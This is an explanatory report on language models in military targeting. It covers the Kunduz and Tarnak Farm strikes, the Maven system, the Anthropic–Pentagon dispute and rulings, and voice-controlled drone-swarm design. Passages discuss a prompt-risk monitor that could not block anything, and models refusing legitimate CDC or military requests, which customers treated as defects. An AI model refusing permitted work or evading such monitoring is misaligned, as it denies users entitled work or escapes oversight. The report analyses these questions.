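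The wording then became vaguer. The controller spoke of "softening the target", and the navigator admitted that he wasn't sure what softening meant. The explanation mentioned targets of opportunity, and soon the navigator and the fire control officer were comparing what each understood by that. Six minutes before the first shot, the crew received an instruction about a "PAX cocktail". PAX is military slang for people, but "PAX cocktail" was not a standard term, so the crew had to guess what it meant.

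The aircrew in the Kunduz airstrike kept asking for confirmation, and the controller kept answering "affirm". The crew could see the building and the controller could not, a difference central to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016). The crew didn't know that he couldn't see it, and each "affirm" meant only that he still wanted them to strike the building he had in mind.

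The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. Doctors Without Borders staff began calling American officials at 2:19. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its own staff. The military investigation had found at least 30 dead.

*Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, published by CENTCOM, the US military command responsible for the region, reports that investigators blamed human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list with the right coordinates, but the crew had no ready access to the list. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He did not call it a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital. The investigation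 identified sixteen service members for possible discipline, and the penalties went as far as removal from command (CENTCOM, 2016). CENTCOM also reports that aircraft now have the no-strike list loaded before takeoff.

Cox thinks the investigators missed the main cause, which he traces to the word "hostile". American rules allow troops to defend themselves against a "hostile act" or "hostile intent". They also allow attacks on a "declared hostile force" that is doing nothing threatening, if someone with the proper authority has declared it hostile. Soldiers also use "hostile" loosely for any enemy. The commander wanted the gunship to protect the Afghan troops from heavy weapons. The controller told the crew that the Taliban held the compound and so the nine people there were hostile. Three of the crew later recalled in sworn statements that he had *declared* them hostile, which he had no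 authority to do. Although this can't explain why the crew was watching a hospital, it may well explain why they fired after watching for 68 minutes without seeing a weapon.

### Tarnak Farm, 2002

On the night of April 17, 2002, Canadian soldiers were training with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, a range near Kandahar, when two American F-16s passed high overhead on their way home. The pilots mistook the firing for an attack on them. The radio instructions they received were clear.

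The rest took less than three minutes, according to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events*, part of the Canadian investigation. The wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, asked permission to fire his cannon. Eight seconds later, controllers in an AWACS radar plane told him to stand by. His flight lead, Major William Umbach, reminded him to make sure these were not friendly troops. At 21:25:00 Greenwich time, the controllers said "hold fire" and asked for more details. Four seconds later, Schmidt reported men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at him, and said he was attacking in self-defence. He released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb at 21:25:39, and it landed 22 seconds later. Ten seconds after the impact, the controllers told the pilots to disengage because there were friendly forces at Kandahar. The bomb killed four Canadians and injured eight.

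*U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) reports that a joint American and Canadian board found the two pilots had failed to exercise flight discipline and had broken the rules of engagement. The board listed failings in their chain of command as contributing factors. Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry also held the pilots primarily responsible. Its *Detailed Findings* state that neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew had heard of the range, partly because the squadron's planners had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack. Schmidt had also failed to mark the firing position properly, so his report lacked the coordinates that might have let the controllers connect it with the exercise.

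The Air Force did not court-martial either man. Umbach received a reprimand for his leadership, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*. In 2004, a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004). Schmidt could no longer fly Air Force aircraft. The general called his self-defence claim a pretext, whereas in the Canadian board's account he really did mistake an infantry exercise for anti-aircraft fire. Even if he did, he was supposed to turn away and wait at a safe distance.

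If the bomb had needed a release code from the AWACS plane, it would not have been dropped. But pilots who were really under fire would also have had to wait for the code, and American rules never take away a commander's right of self-defence. That exception also mattered at Kunduz where, according to Cox, the controller justified the strike as self-defence, so nobody above the ground commander had to approve it. A drone has no crew to protect, so the case for exempting it is much weaker, though a commander might still want to use one to defend nearby troops.

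### When a language model is the listener

In a voice-controlled drone swarm, a language model would take the place of the fire direction center or the pilot. Some of the safeguards in these procedures would work at least as well with software, but others depend on the listener being a person.

Format and read-back are the easiest to keep. By the night of the strike, the ground team at Kunduz had been fighting for days on very little sleep, and CENTCOM named fatigue as a factor. A program can reliably reject an order with a missing line at any hour. People skip steps even when they know them. In 2014 an American air strike in Afghanistan killed five US soldiers and an Afghan sergeant. FEDweek's *Poor Communication, Execution Led to ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident* quotes the investigators' conclusion that standard procedures, effective communication and a better understanding of what the team's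 equipment could do would have avoided it. But enforcing a format doesn't require a language model. The 2014 edition of the American close air support manual already discusses digitally aided attacks, in which controllers can send the brief as data.

Read-back would have helped as little at Kunduz as in the firefight Ramos recalls. A model could have repeated the description flawlessly, and the controller would have said "affirm" again. Checking the ordered coordinates against the no-strike list would have found nothing wrong, because those coordinates were right. To catch the mistake, software would have had to compare where the guns were pointing with the location in the order, or with the list. The crew had noticed early on that the complex was about 300 metres from the coordinates, but had explained the gap away.

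A human listener's knowledge of the situation is not as clear an advantage over software as one might expect. The crew over Kunduz saw unarmed people walking about, the kind of detail a commander hopes a listener will notice, but never told the ground commander. The facts that could have saved lives were in files, a no-strike list in one case and the paperwork for a firing range in the other. Software with access to those files could have checked them in less than a second.

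Shared training is harder to replace. When the phrase "PAX cocktail" came over the radio, the crew knew at once that it wasn't a proper term, because they had learned the proper ones. A language model has learned from text in which "visual", "repeat" and "hostile" carry all their ordinary meanings, and it can produce a plausible reading of almost any phrase. Developers can train a model on the military vocabulary and set it to query anything outside it. Such a model might even have been more persistent than the navigator. Shared training also has a drawback, since people who trust each other may be slow to intervene. At 2:33 a.m. someone at the special operations headquarters announced that the gunship was hitting the trauma center, but the firing went on for four more minutes. An officer there, probably the chief of operations, later said that his first reaction was to do nothing, because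 he always gave a commander acting in self-defence the benefit of the doubt.

A human listener can also refuse an order. The gunship's crew could have declined to fire, but after an hour of doubt they fired. Schmidt used the same freedom to attack after the controllers had told him to hold. Software that cannot release a weapon while a "hold" is in force would not have attacked. But it would also have no independent reason to refuse a lawful-looking order that seemed wrong, unless its designers had given it one.

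Punishment has no obvious equivalent for a model. A pilot who knows that an investigation may follow has a personal reason to be careful, and the public can see someone answer for the deaths. Legal responsibility for a model's mistake is a separate question, but Cox's criticism of the Kunduz penalties is relevant to it. He argues that reprimanding the people involved left the confusion over "hostile" in the rules, where it could mislead the next crew. If the listener were a model, there would be no crew to reprimand. Investigators might then look harder at the institution's faults, or nobody might be held accountable.

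Machines are better than people at keeping records. Investigators had the gunship's video and radio transcripts, but no direct record of the description that the Afghan soldiers gave, and the ground commander couldn't recall the name of the man who had passed it on. A model in that position could have stored every word it received and every command it sent, but not a reliable account of why it turned those words into those commands.

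Spoken authorization works tolerably well when two trained, accountable people keep to a narrow script. Free conversation with a model drops the script and replaces one of the people. Given the midnight order about the launchers, a fire direction center would not accept "north of the river" as a location. A controller could approximate the order with a Type 3 clearance, but would have to give the pilot a target location, the positions of friendly troops and the restrictions, and hear the pilot read back the critical items. The commander would have to decide during that exchange which launchers she meant. A model can assume the most likely answer and proceed without asking. Its designers could make it stop and ask for each missing item, but that would take up some of the time that plain speech was supposed to save.

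## Which targeting systems use language models today?

The US military has used a language model in connection with its operations since 2024. The model is part of software that helps staffs find and choose targets, several steps before anyone fires. No government has publicly acknowledged letting a language model command a weapon in combat.

Court records and officials' public statements establish that the military uses these models, but most accounts of what the models did in particular operations come from newspapers citing unnamed sources. Much of what the public knows about the software's abilities comes from companies trying to sell it.

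### Inside the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The first algorithms picked out objects of interest in the footage, and people decided what to do about them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, describes this use as a non-lethal application with lethal implications.

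Those algorithms recognized images but could not read or write text. The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. Staff can use the same software to turn a detection into a target and pass it to a unit that can strike. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget. The designation covers the whole system, and the language model inside it can be replaced.

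The language model handles the text that accompanies the images. When an officer types a question, software of this kind typically searches the reports it holds, gives the relevant ones to the model along with the question, and displays the answer. The officer might ask for every report that mentions an air defense site, a one-page summary of last night's activity there, a ranking of forty such sites by importance, or three ways to attack one of them. To draft attack options, the model can call programs that calculate range or flight time. Ranking and drafting can affect what is attacked and how, because a busy commander may never get to the thirtieth site on a list and will probably choose from the options on the page.

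In a 2023 promotional video from Palantir, an operator watching eastern Europe uses a language-model assistant to plan an attack. After an alert about enemy equipment, he asks the assistant what unit it might belong to and sends a drone for a closer look, which reveals a tank. He then asks for three ways to attack it. The assistant suggests an aircraft, long-range artillery or a ground team with anti-tank missiles, and the operator sends the options to his commander. The video is good evidence of what Palantir had designed, but it is an advertisement and may not reflect what soldiers do.

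### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The following month, Ramkumar, Hagey and Bergengruen of The Wall Street Journal reported in *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* that the military had used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude's role in the raid has never become public, and could have been anything from translating documents to helping plan the assault.

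A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly supports the report. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a complaint by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a firm that supplies operational software, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology during an operation. Neither side disputes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The passage doesn't name the operation, but it shows that both sides accept that Claude played some part in one.

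The war with Iran began on February 28, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. His order gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Claude stayed in Maven. On March 4, Copp, Dwoskin and Duncan of The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the system, reported in *Pentagon Leverages AI in Iran Strikes amid Feud with Anthropic* that Maven, which included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander leading the campaign, said publicly that month that AI tools were helping his staff sift through large amounts of data and that people made the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say which models the staff used.

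Maven also contains image recognition and ordinary databases, so Claude may have contributed little to a target that "Maven suggested". The Pentagon has not published how many suggestions officers rejected or how long they spent on each. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that AI-assisted targeting has accelerated target generation, but the works it cites date from 2014 and 2016. The newspaper reports are better evidence. They show that a language model was part of the targeting process in a major war, but not how much difference it made, including in cases that went wrong, such as the strike on a school in Minab.

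### Five uses, from summaries to firing commands

Language models can be used at several steps between finding a target and firing. People have fewer chances to catch a model's mistake when its output is used at a later step.

| Use | What still has to happen before a weapon fires | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing intelligence | Someone proposes a target, and all the later steps follow | Officers describe it on the record |
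| Nominating targets | An officer approves the target, staff assign a weapon and a crew fires | Newspapers report it in the Iran war, citing unnamed people |
| Proposing courses of action | A commander picks an option and orders it | Contracts, demonstrations and research, with little on real strikes |
| Drafting orders | An officer checks the order and issues it | Demonstrations and signs of wide use for staff papers, but no confirmed strike |
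| Commanding weapons | Nothing, unless a person or a lock holds the weapon back | A company's live demonstration and a Pentagon contest, but no confirmed combat use |

The evidence is strongest for summarizing. In 2025, James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review interviewed Marine intelligence officers who had used a language model at sea in the Pacific the year before. One used it to translate and summarize foreign news, and another to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports. The officers gave their names, and nothing they described is surprising.

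A language model starts to influence who gets attacked when it helps nominate targets, and what the public knows about this use depends on the Post's sources. An error made well before firing can still cause serious harm, as the misleading description at Kunduz showed.

In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a project to bring AI agents into the planning of courses of action at the American military headquarters for Europe and for the Indo-Pacific. Army researchers had already tested the idea in *COA-GPT* (2024). They gave a language model a commander's mission and a description of the terrain, and it wrote plans within seconds for a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The researchers then revised the plans through conversation with the model. A game has fixed rules and a complete list of units, so the test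 is better evidence of the model's speed than of how good such plans would be in a war.

The use of language models for drafting is probably spreading faster than the public record shows. In September 2026 an unnamed official told a reporter that his staff could not bring him work unless they had run it through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service for unclassified work. No official has confirmed that a model wrote a strike order.

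The American startup Scout AI has tested the last use, as Will Knight described in Wired in February 2026. The company gave a large language model a plain-language order to destroy a truck it had placed at a military base. The model passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones, and a drone found the truck and blew it up. The Pentagon is pursuing something similar with its prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms. Scout AI's test doesn't contradict Horowitz's account of the Pentagon's own programs, since a startup can build systems outside them.

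### China, Israel, Ukraine and Russia

Many foreign systems that journalists call "AI targeting" contain no language model. Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers described to the magazine +972 in 2024, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. It could produce a list of human targets without interpreting ordinary language.

Israel has also used language technology. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke of the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI products rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Software transcribed and translated intercepted conversations, and officers could check the results against the military's own targeting systems. One intelligence officer told the reporters that the software had mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip of a grenade launcher, and that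 the person checking the translation missed the error at first. The same year, Davies and Abraham reported in The Guardian that an Israeli intelligence unit was training its own language model on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. They could not establish whether it had gone into service. These uses belong at the summarizing end of the table, though a mistranslation can still put someone on a target list.

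Chinese sources show ambitions more than deployments. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a freely available model from the American company Meta, into a military question-and-answer tool called ChatBIT. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that university researchers claimed a DeepSeek-based planner could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Research papers, patents and trade-fair displays often present capabilities that an army does not yet have in the field, and China publishes little about its operations.

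In Ukraine and Russia, the AI most directly tied to weapons is image-recognition software, like that on the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine also uses such software to find equipment in drone video. Both armies have strong reasons to use language models on intercepted radio traffic, but there is no good public evidence that either uses one to nominate targets or command weapons.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

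AI companies limit what customers may do with their models through usage policies in their contracts. Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Judge Lin's account of the emails that followed shows that the two sides disagreed on substance. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.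 Better models would weaken his reliability argument, which was about the models of early 2026, but would strengthen his argument about surveillance.

The Pentagon argued that Congress and the president set the limits on the use of force, and that a company that adds its own is overruling people whom voters can remove. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be absurd for an officer facing incoming missiles. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a policy that allows exceptions only by telephone does give the company a say even during an attack.

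On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk designation to guard against sabotage by adversaries. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

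### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the Pentagon designated it under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and instead cited its lack of trust in the company.

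The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on September 25 under the other statute. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot alter a model it has already delivered does not remove this concern, because Anthropic also trains the next version. Pentagon testing of each new model before it goes into service should reduce the risk but not eliminate it. At the hearing in May, another judge in the majority, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, a description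 that also applies to every model that could replace it.

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

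### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and it later published some of the wording. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The agreement also cites Directive 3000.09 for the testing such systems must undergo.

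That limit depends mainly on the condition about department policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the agreement adds little to what the Pentagon had already forbidden itself. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where Pentagon policy allowed more. OpenAI replied to critics that its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The new directive that the White House ordered in June may test that reading.

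OpenAI also pointed to safeguards outside the wording. Its models would run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safety software and has staff with security clearances, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Running only in the cloud rules out an onboard model, but a model in a data center can still assign targets to drones by radio. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The disagreement is still substantive, because OpenAI's arrangement gives the company more ability to notice misuse than Anthropic had, but its written limit on weapons is weaker.

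### Why neither a contract nor a refusal is an interlock

Anthropic had the stricter contract but no way to prevent a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government version of Claude included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to send out drones that chose their own targets, he would have broken the contract, but Anthropic could not have stopped him. If it found out about the attack afterward, it could have sued or refused to supply the next model.

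The model can refuse earlier, by not writing the plan or not sending the tool call. This can prevent harm, especially when the person asking has made a mistake and stops because of the refusal. But the model judges a request by its text, and many targeting requests look harmless as text. A request to rank twenty vehicles by the threat they pose reads the same whether an officer will study the answer or a drone will act on it.

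Customers also treat unwanted refusals as defects. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Disease researchers have good reasons to ask alarming questions, and Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. A military customer can ask for the same help or change suppliers. The Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models within months, which removed any refusals particular to Claude. Changing models would not have removed a warhead's requirement for a release code.

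The dispute was therefore about who may set limits, and nobody in it proposed a lock on a weapon. An AI company that held the key to a hard interlock would have a much stronger form of the veto that Hegseth objected to, but if a military officer held the key, the decision would stay inside the chain of command.

### Suppliers and the planned drone command

Michael told reporters that by September 10, 2026, about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". Vincent quotes Michael, who was defending a decision he had helped to make, as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s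 Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

OpenAI and xAI are therefore the suppliers whose models officials have publicly said are in Maven. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a longer list of companies for its classified networks, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. These agreements are not evidence that a company's model helps choose targets, since the same networks carry logistics, maintenance and personnel work. Michael said the Pentagon was using several suppliers because depending on any single one had been a mistake. Using several also reduces the effect of a refusal by any one model or company.

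People with access to a model can't always use it to take actions. One official complained to Vincent in September that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox. Under those restrictions, a model can suggest an order, but a person has to copy and send it. The official wanted the restrictions removed because they slowed him down, and the Pentagon was already training sailors to build agents.

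Such agents might one day direct drones under a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the plan on September 30, and the command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that calls for a nominee to lead the command by January 7, 2027, and for limited operations to begin by October 1. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems with industry. The mission statement doesn't specify how commanders will give those systems orders, or whether language models will pass them on. Such a command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already has if legislation does not come.

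## How does a plain-language order become a command, and where can it go wrong?

The Pentagon wants its commanders to direct drones in ordinary English. On January 13, 2026, it offered up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles. A language model, or something much like one, would sit between the person who gives an order and the machines that carry it out.

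### The Orchestrator challenge

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is part of Special Operations Command. Each drone now needs at least one trained operator to steer it through all but the simplest tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). The organizers want one service member without special training to command a whole formation.

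Their guidance to companies includes sample orders. One puts five craft in "echelon left", a slanted line. Another tells the vehicles to stay put and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". *Team Players*, a trade-magazine article by Strachan, quotes a third: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." Anyone can see whether five craft are in a line, but deciding what counts as a threat takes judgment, and the second order doesn't specify whose judgment applies.

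Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, argued in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) that commanders should be able to work as they already do, through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", rather than by clicking through menus or programming behaviors. Plain language has advantages. The officer who knows the purpose of an attack seldom enters the waypoints, and anyone who re-enters an order by hand can make a mistake. A commander can also give instructions that a menu has no option for, such as "the eastern one first". Speaking leaves a soldier's hands and eyes free.

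Donovan added the condition that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". To meet this demanding standard, the operator has to know how the software interpreted the order as well as what the order was.

Most of what the public knows about the entrants comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI won a place with a joint entry. The contest has five phases, starting with software alone. Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination", so the organizers want more than formation flying.

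OpenAI had a narrower role, as a partner of two defense companies that the Pentagon selected. Its technology would translate spoken commands into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Anthropic proposed something similar during its dispute with the Pentagon. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, republished from Bloomberg, describes a plan in which Claude would translate a commander's intent and coordinate the fleet but make no targeting or weapons decisions. Anthropic thought this stayed within its own limit on fully autonomous weapons because a person could still watch the swarm and stop it. The Pentagon did not select the proposal, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

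Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but told the government on February 11, after an internal ethics review, that it was leaving. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, and some of the employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed.

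Some defense officials also told Manson that generative AI should only translate and should not control how the drones behave. Several worried about a system that turned a voice into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

The contest was scheduled to last six months. On November 19, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced and said it would publish results when the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So the most relevant evidence on how often these systems get an order right remains unpublished.

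### From speech to dispatch

Designs differ, but a spoken order has to pass through roughly eight steps. The example here is the commander's midnight order: "Strike the launchers north of the river if they move before dawn, and stay clear of the village."

The first step is speech recognition, in which software matches sounds to words and favors sequences of words that usually go together. In a noisy vehicle this often recovers a half-heard word, but it can also replace an unusual word with a common one. If "north of the river" comes out as "mouth of the river", the sentence still makes sense, and nothing later in the process will look odd. Numbers are harder, since "fifteen" and "fifty" fit equally well into most orders. Breaking Defense calls voice control probably the biggest challenge in the project, because voice systems lag behind those that take typed text.

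The model then interprets the order by identifying the action, objects, place, condition and restriction, and how these connect. It also needs the earlier conversation and a map to determine which river and village the commander means.

The commander did not say how many drones to send, which warheads to use, or what a drone should do if it loses its radio link or finds a fuel truck parked beside a launcher. The software can ask her, apply a default that an officer set in advance, or let the model choose. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps and make assumptions. A default may not suit the situation, but it is the same every time and a reviewer can read it beforehand.

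The model then writes a structured plan. For this order, the plan might contain three drones on watch, each with an attack task that waits for a launcher to move, an area to avoid and a time when everything lapses. The model also turns vague words into numbers, so "dawn" becomes 05:12 and "stay clear" becomes a line 300 metres outside the last house. The commander chose neither figure, but on a screen both look much more exact than the original words.

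The model then turns the plan into tool calls. Even if the plan is sound, the model may swap two coordinates or give local time where the program uses Greenwich time. A restriction can also get lost because the receiving program has no field for it. If the program has a field for areas where drones may not fly but none for areas where they may not strike, the model has to enter "stay clear" in the wrong field or leave it out.

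In the read-back, the system reports what it is about to do. A model can write a correct summary but still generate the wrong tool calls. Software can avoid this mismatch by building the read-back directly from the calls and drawing them on the map.

The commander then gives her approval. In practice, she approves whatever the tool calls allow, which may be wider or narrower than what she has in mind. Whether commanders look closely enough to notice the difference is a separate question.

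The last step is dispatch, when the instructions go out by radio. A drone may receive its attack task and miss the later message that cancels it. The organizers told companies to plan for broken links and to show operators how much contact they had, "preventing false assumptions of control". They also want the software to adapt its plan as new information arrives, without stopping to ask for instructions, so the software keeps translating the order after approval. If a launcher drives behind a hill and the software redraws the search area to follow it, nobody has approved the new area.

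### What the midnight order leaves open

The words of the midnight order allow quite different attacks.

| Words | One reading | Another reading | When the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the launchers" | The three on her screen | Anything there that fires rockets or missiles | A fourth launcher arrives at 2 a.m. |
| "they" | Only a launcher that moves | All of them, once one moves | One leaves and two stay |
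| "move" | Drive away | Any motion, such as raising the launch rails | A crew services its launcher without leaving |
| "dawn" | First light, perhaps an hour before sunrise | Sunrise | A launcher leaves in the half-light |
| "before dawn" | The launcher must move by then | The strike must happen by then | A launcher leaves a minute before the deadline and the drone is five minutes away |
| "stay clear" | No drone flies over the village | No blast reaches a house | A launcher stops 200 metres from the last house |

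A sentence with six phrases that each have two readings can be read in 2⁶, or 64, ways. Some of these are far-fetched, and on most nights nearly all 64 would lead to the same result, because no fourth launcher turns up and nothing moves in the half-light. Testing on a hundred quiet nights would therefore reveal hardly any of the differences.

Knowing the purpose of the order would settle several of them. If the commander is afraid that the launchers will fire on a bridge, raising the rails is the movement she cares about, but it is irrelevant if she is afraid of losing track of them. Orders that state "desired effects", as Donovan wants, would therefore help. But an order that states an effect can leave the choice of targets more open than before. For example, "Keep the bridge safe until dawn" explains the purpose but doesn't name a target.

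OpenAI, Anthropic and the worried officials all distinguished between translating an order and choosing targets. That distinction is clear for "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names the craft and the formation and leaves the model to supply only the spacing. But when the model translates "the launchers" into three sets of coordinates, or into a standing instruction to attack any launcher in an area, it is also doing part of the target selection. A company can keep its model away from the weapon's controls and still have it determine what the weapon will hit.

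The line between the human's decisions and the machine's is easiest to keep when the choice of target never passes through language. On January 8, the Pentagon ran an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one drone led three expendable ones against three simulated tanks. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. In the Pentagon's video, though, the narrator says the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Both accounts can be true if the drone was finding targets the operator had already picked, but someone who saw only the video would assume that the drone had picked them.

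### How errors add up

Read-back and approval are checks. Each of the other six steps produces something that the next one depends on. If each of the six is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be right about 94% of the time (0.99⁶). Roughly one order in seventeen would contain a mistake. If a commander gave ten orders a night, all ten would be free of mistakes on only about 55% of nights.

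Errors in a chain like this are probably not independent, because noise, haste and vague wording make several steps harder at once. This overlap would raise the share of orders that come through correctly, up to 99% if the failures all fell on the same orders. However the failures are spread, the share can't fall below 94%, provided that each step is right 99% of the time on the orders it gets. That condition is the weak point, because a step that scores 99% on clean test sentences may do much worse with a tired officer shouting over an engine, or with a garbled result from the step before.

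A check is much less useful if it is prone to the same mistakes as the step it checks. A read-back that caught nine mistakes in ten would cut the share of faulty orders from 6% to 0.6%. But if the model that misread "launchers" also writes the read-back from that misreading, the read-back will repeat the mistake, and it will go uncaught unless the commander spots it in the wording.

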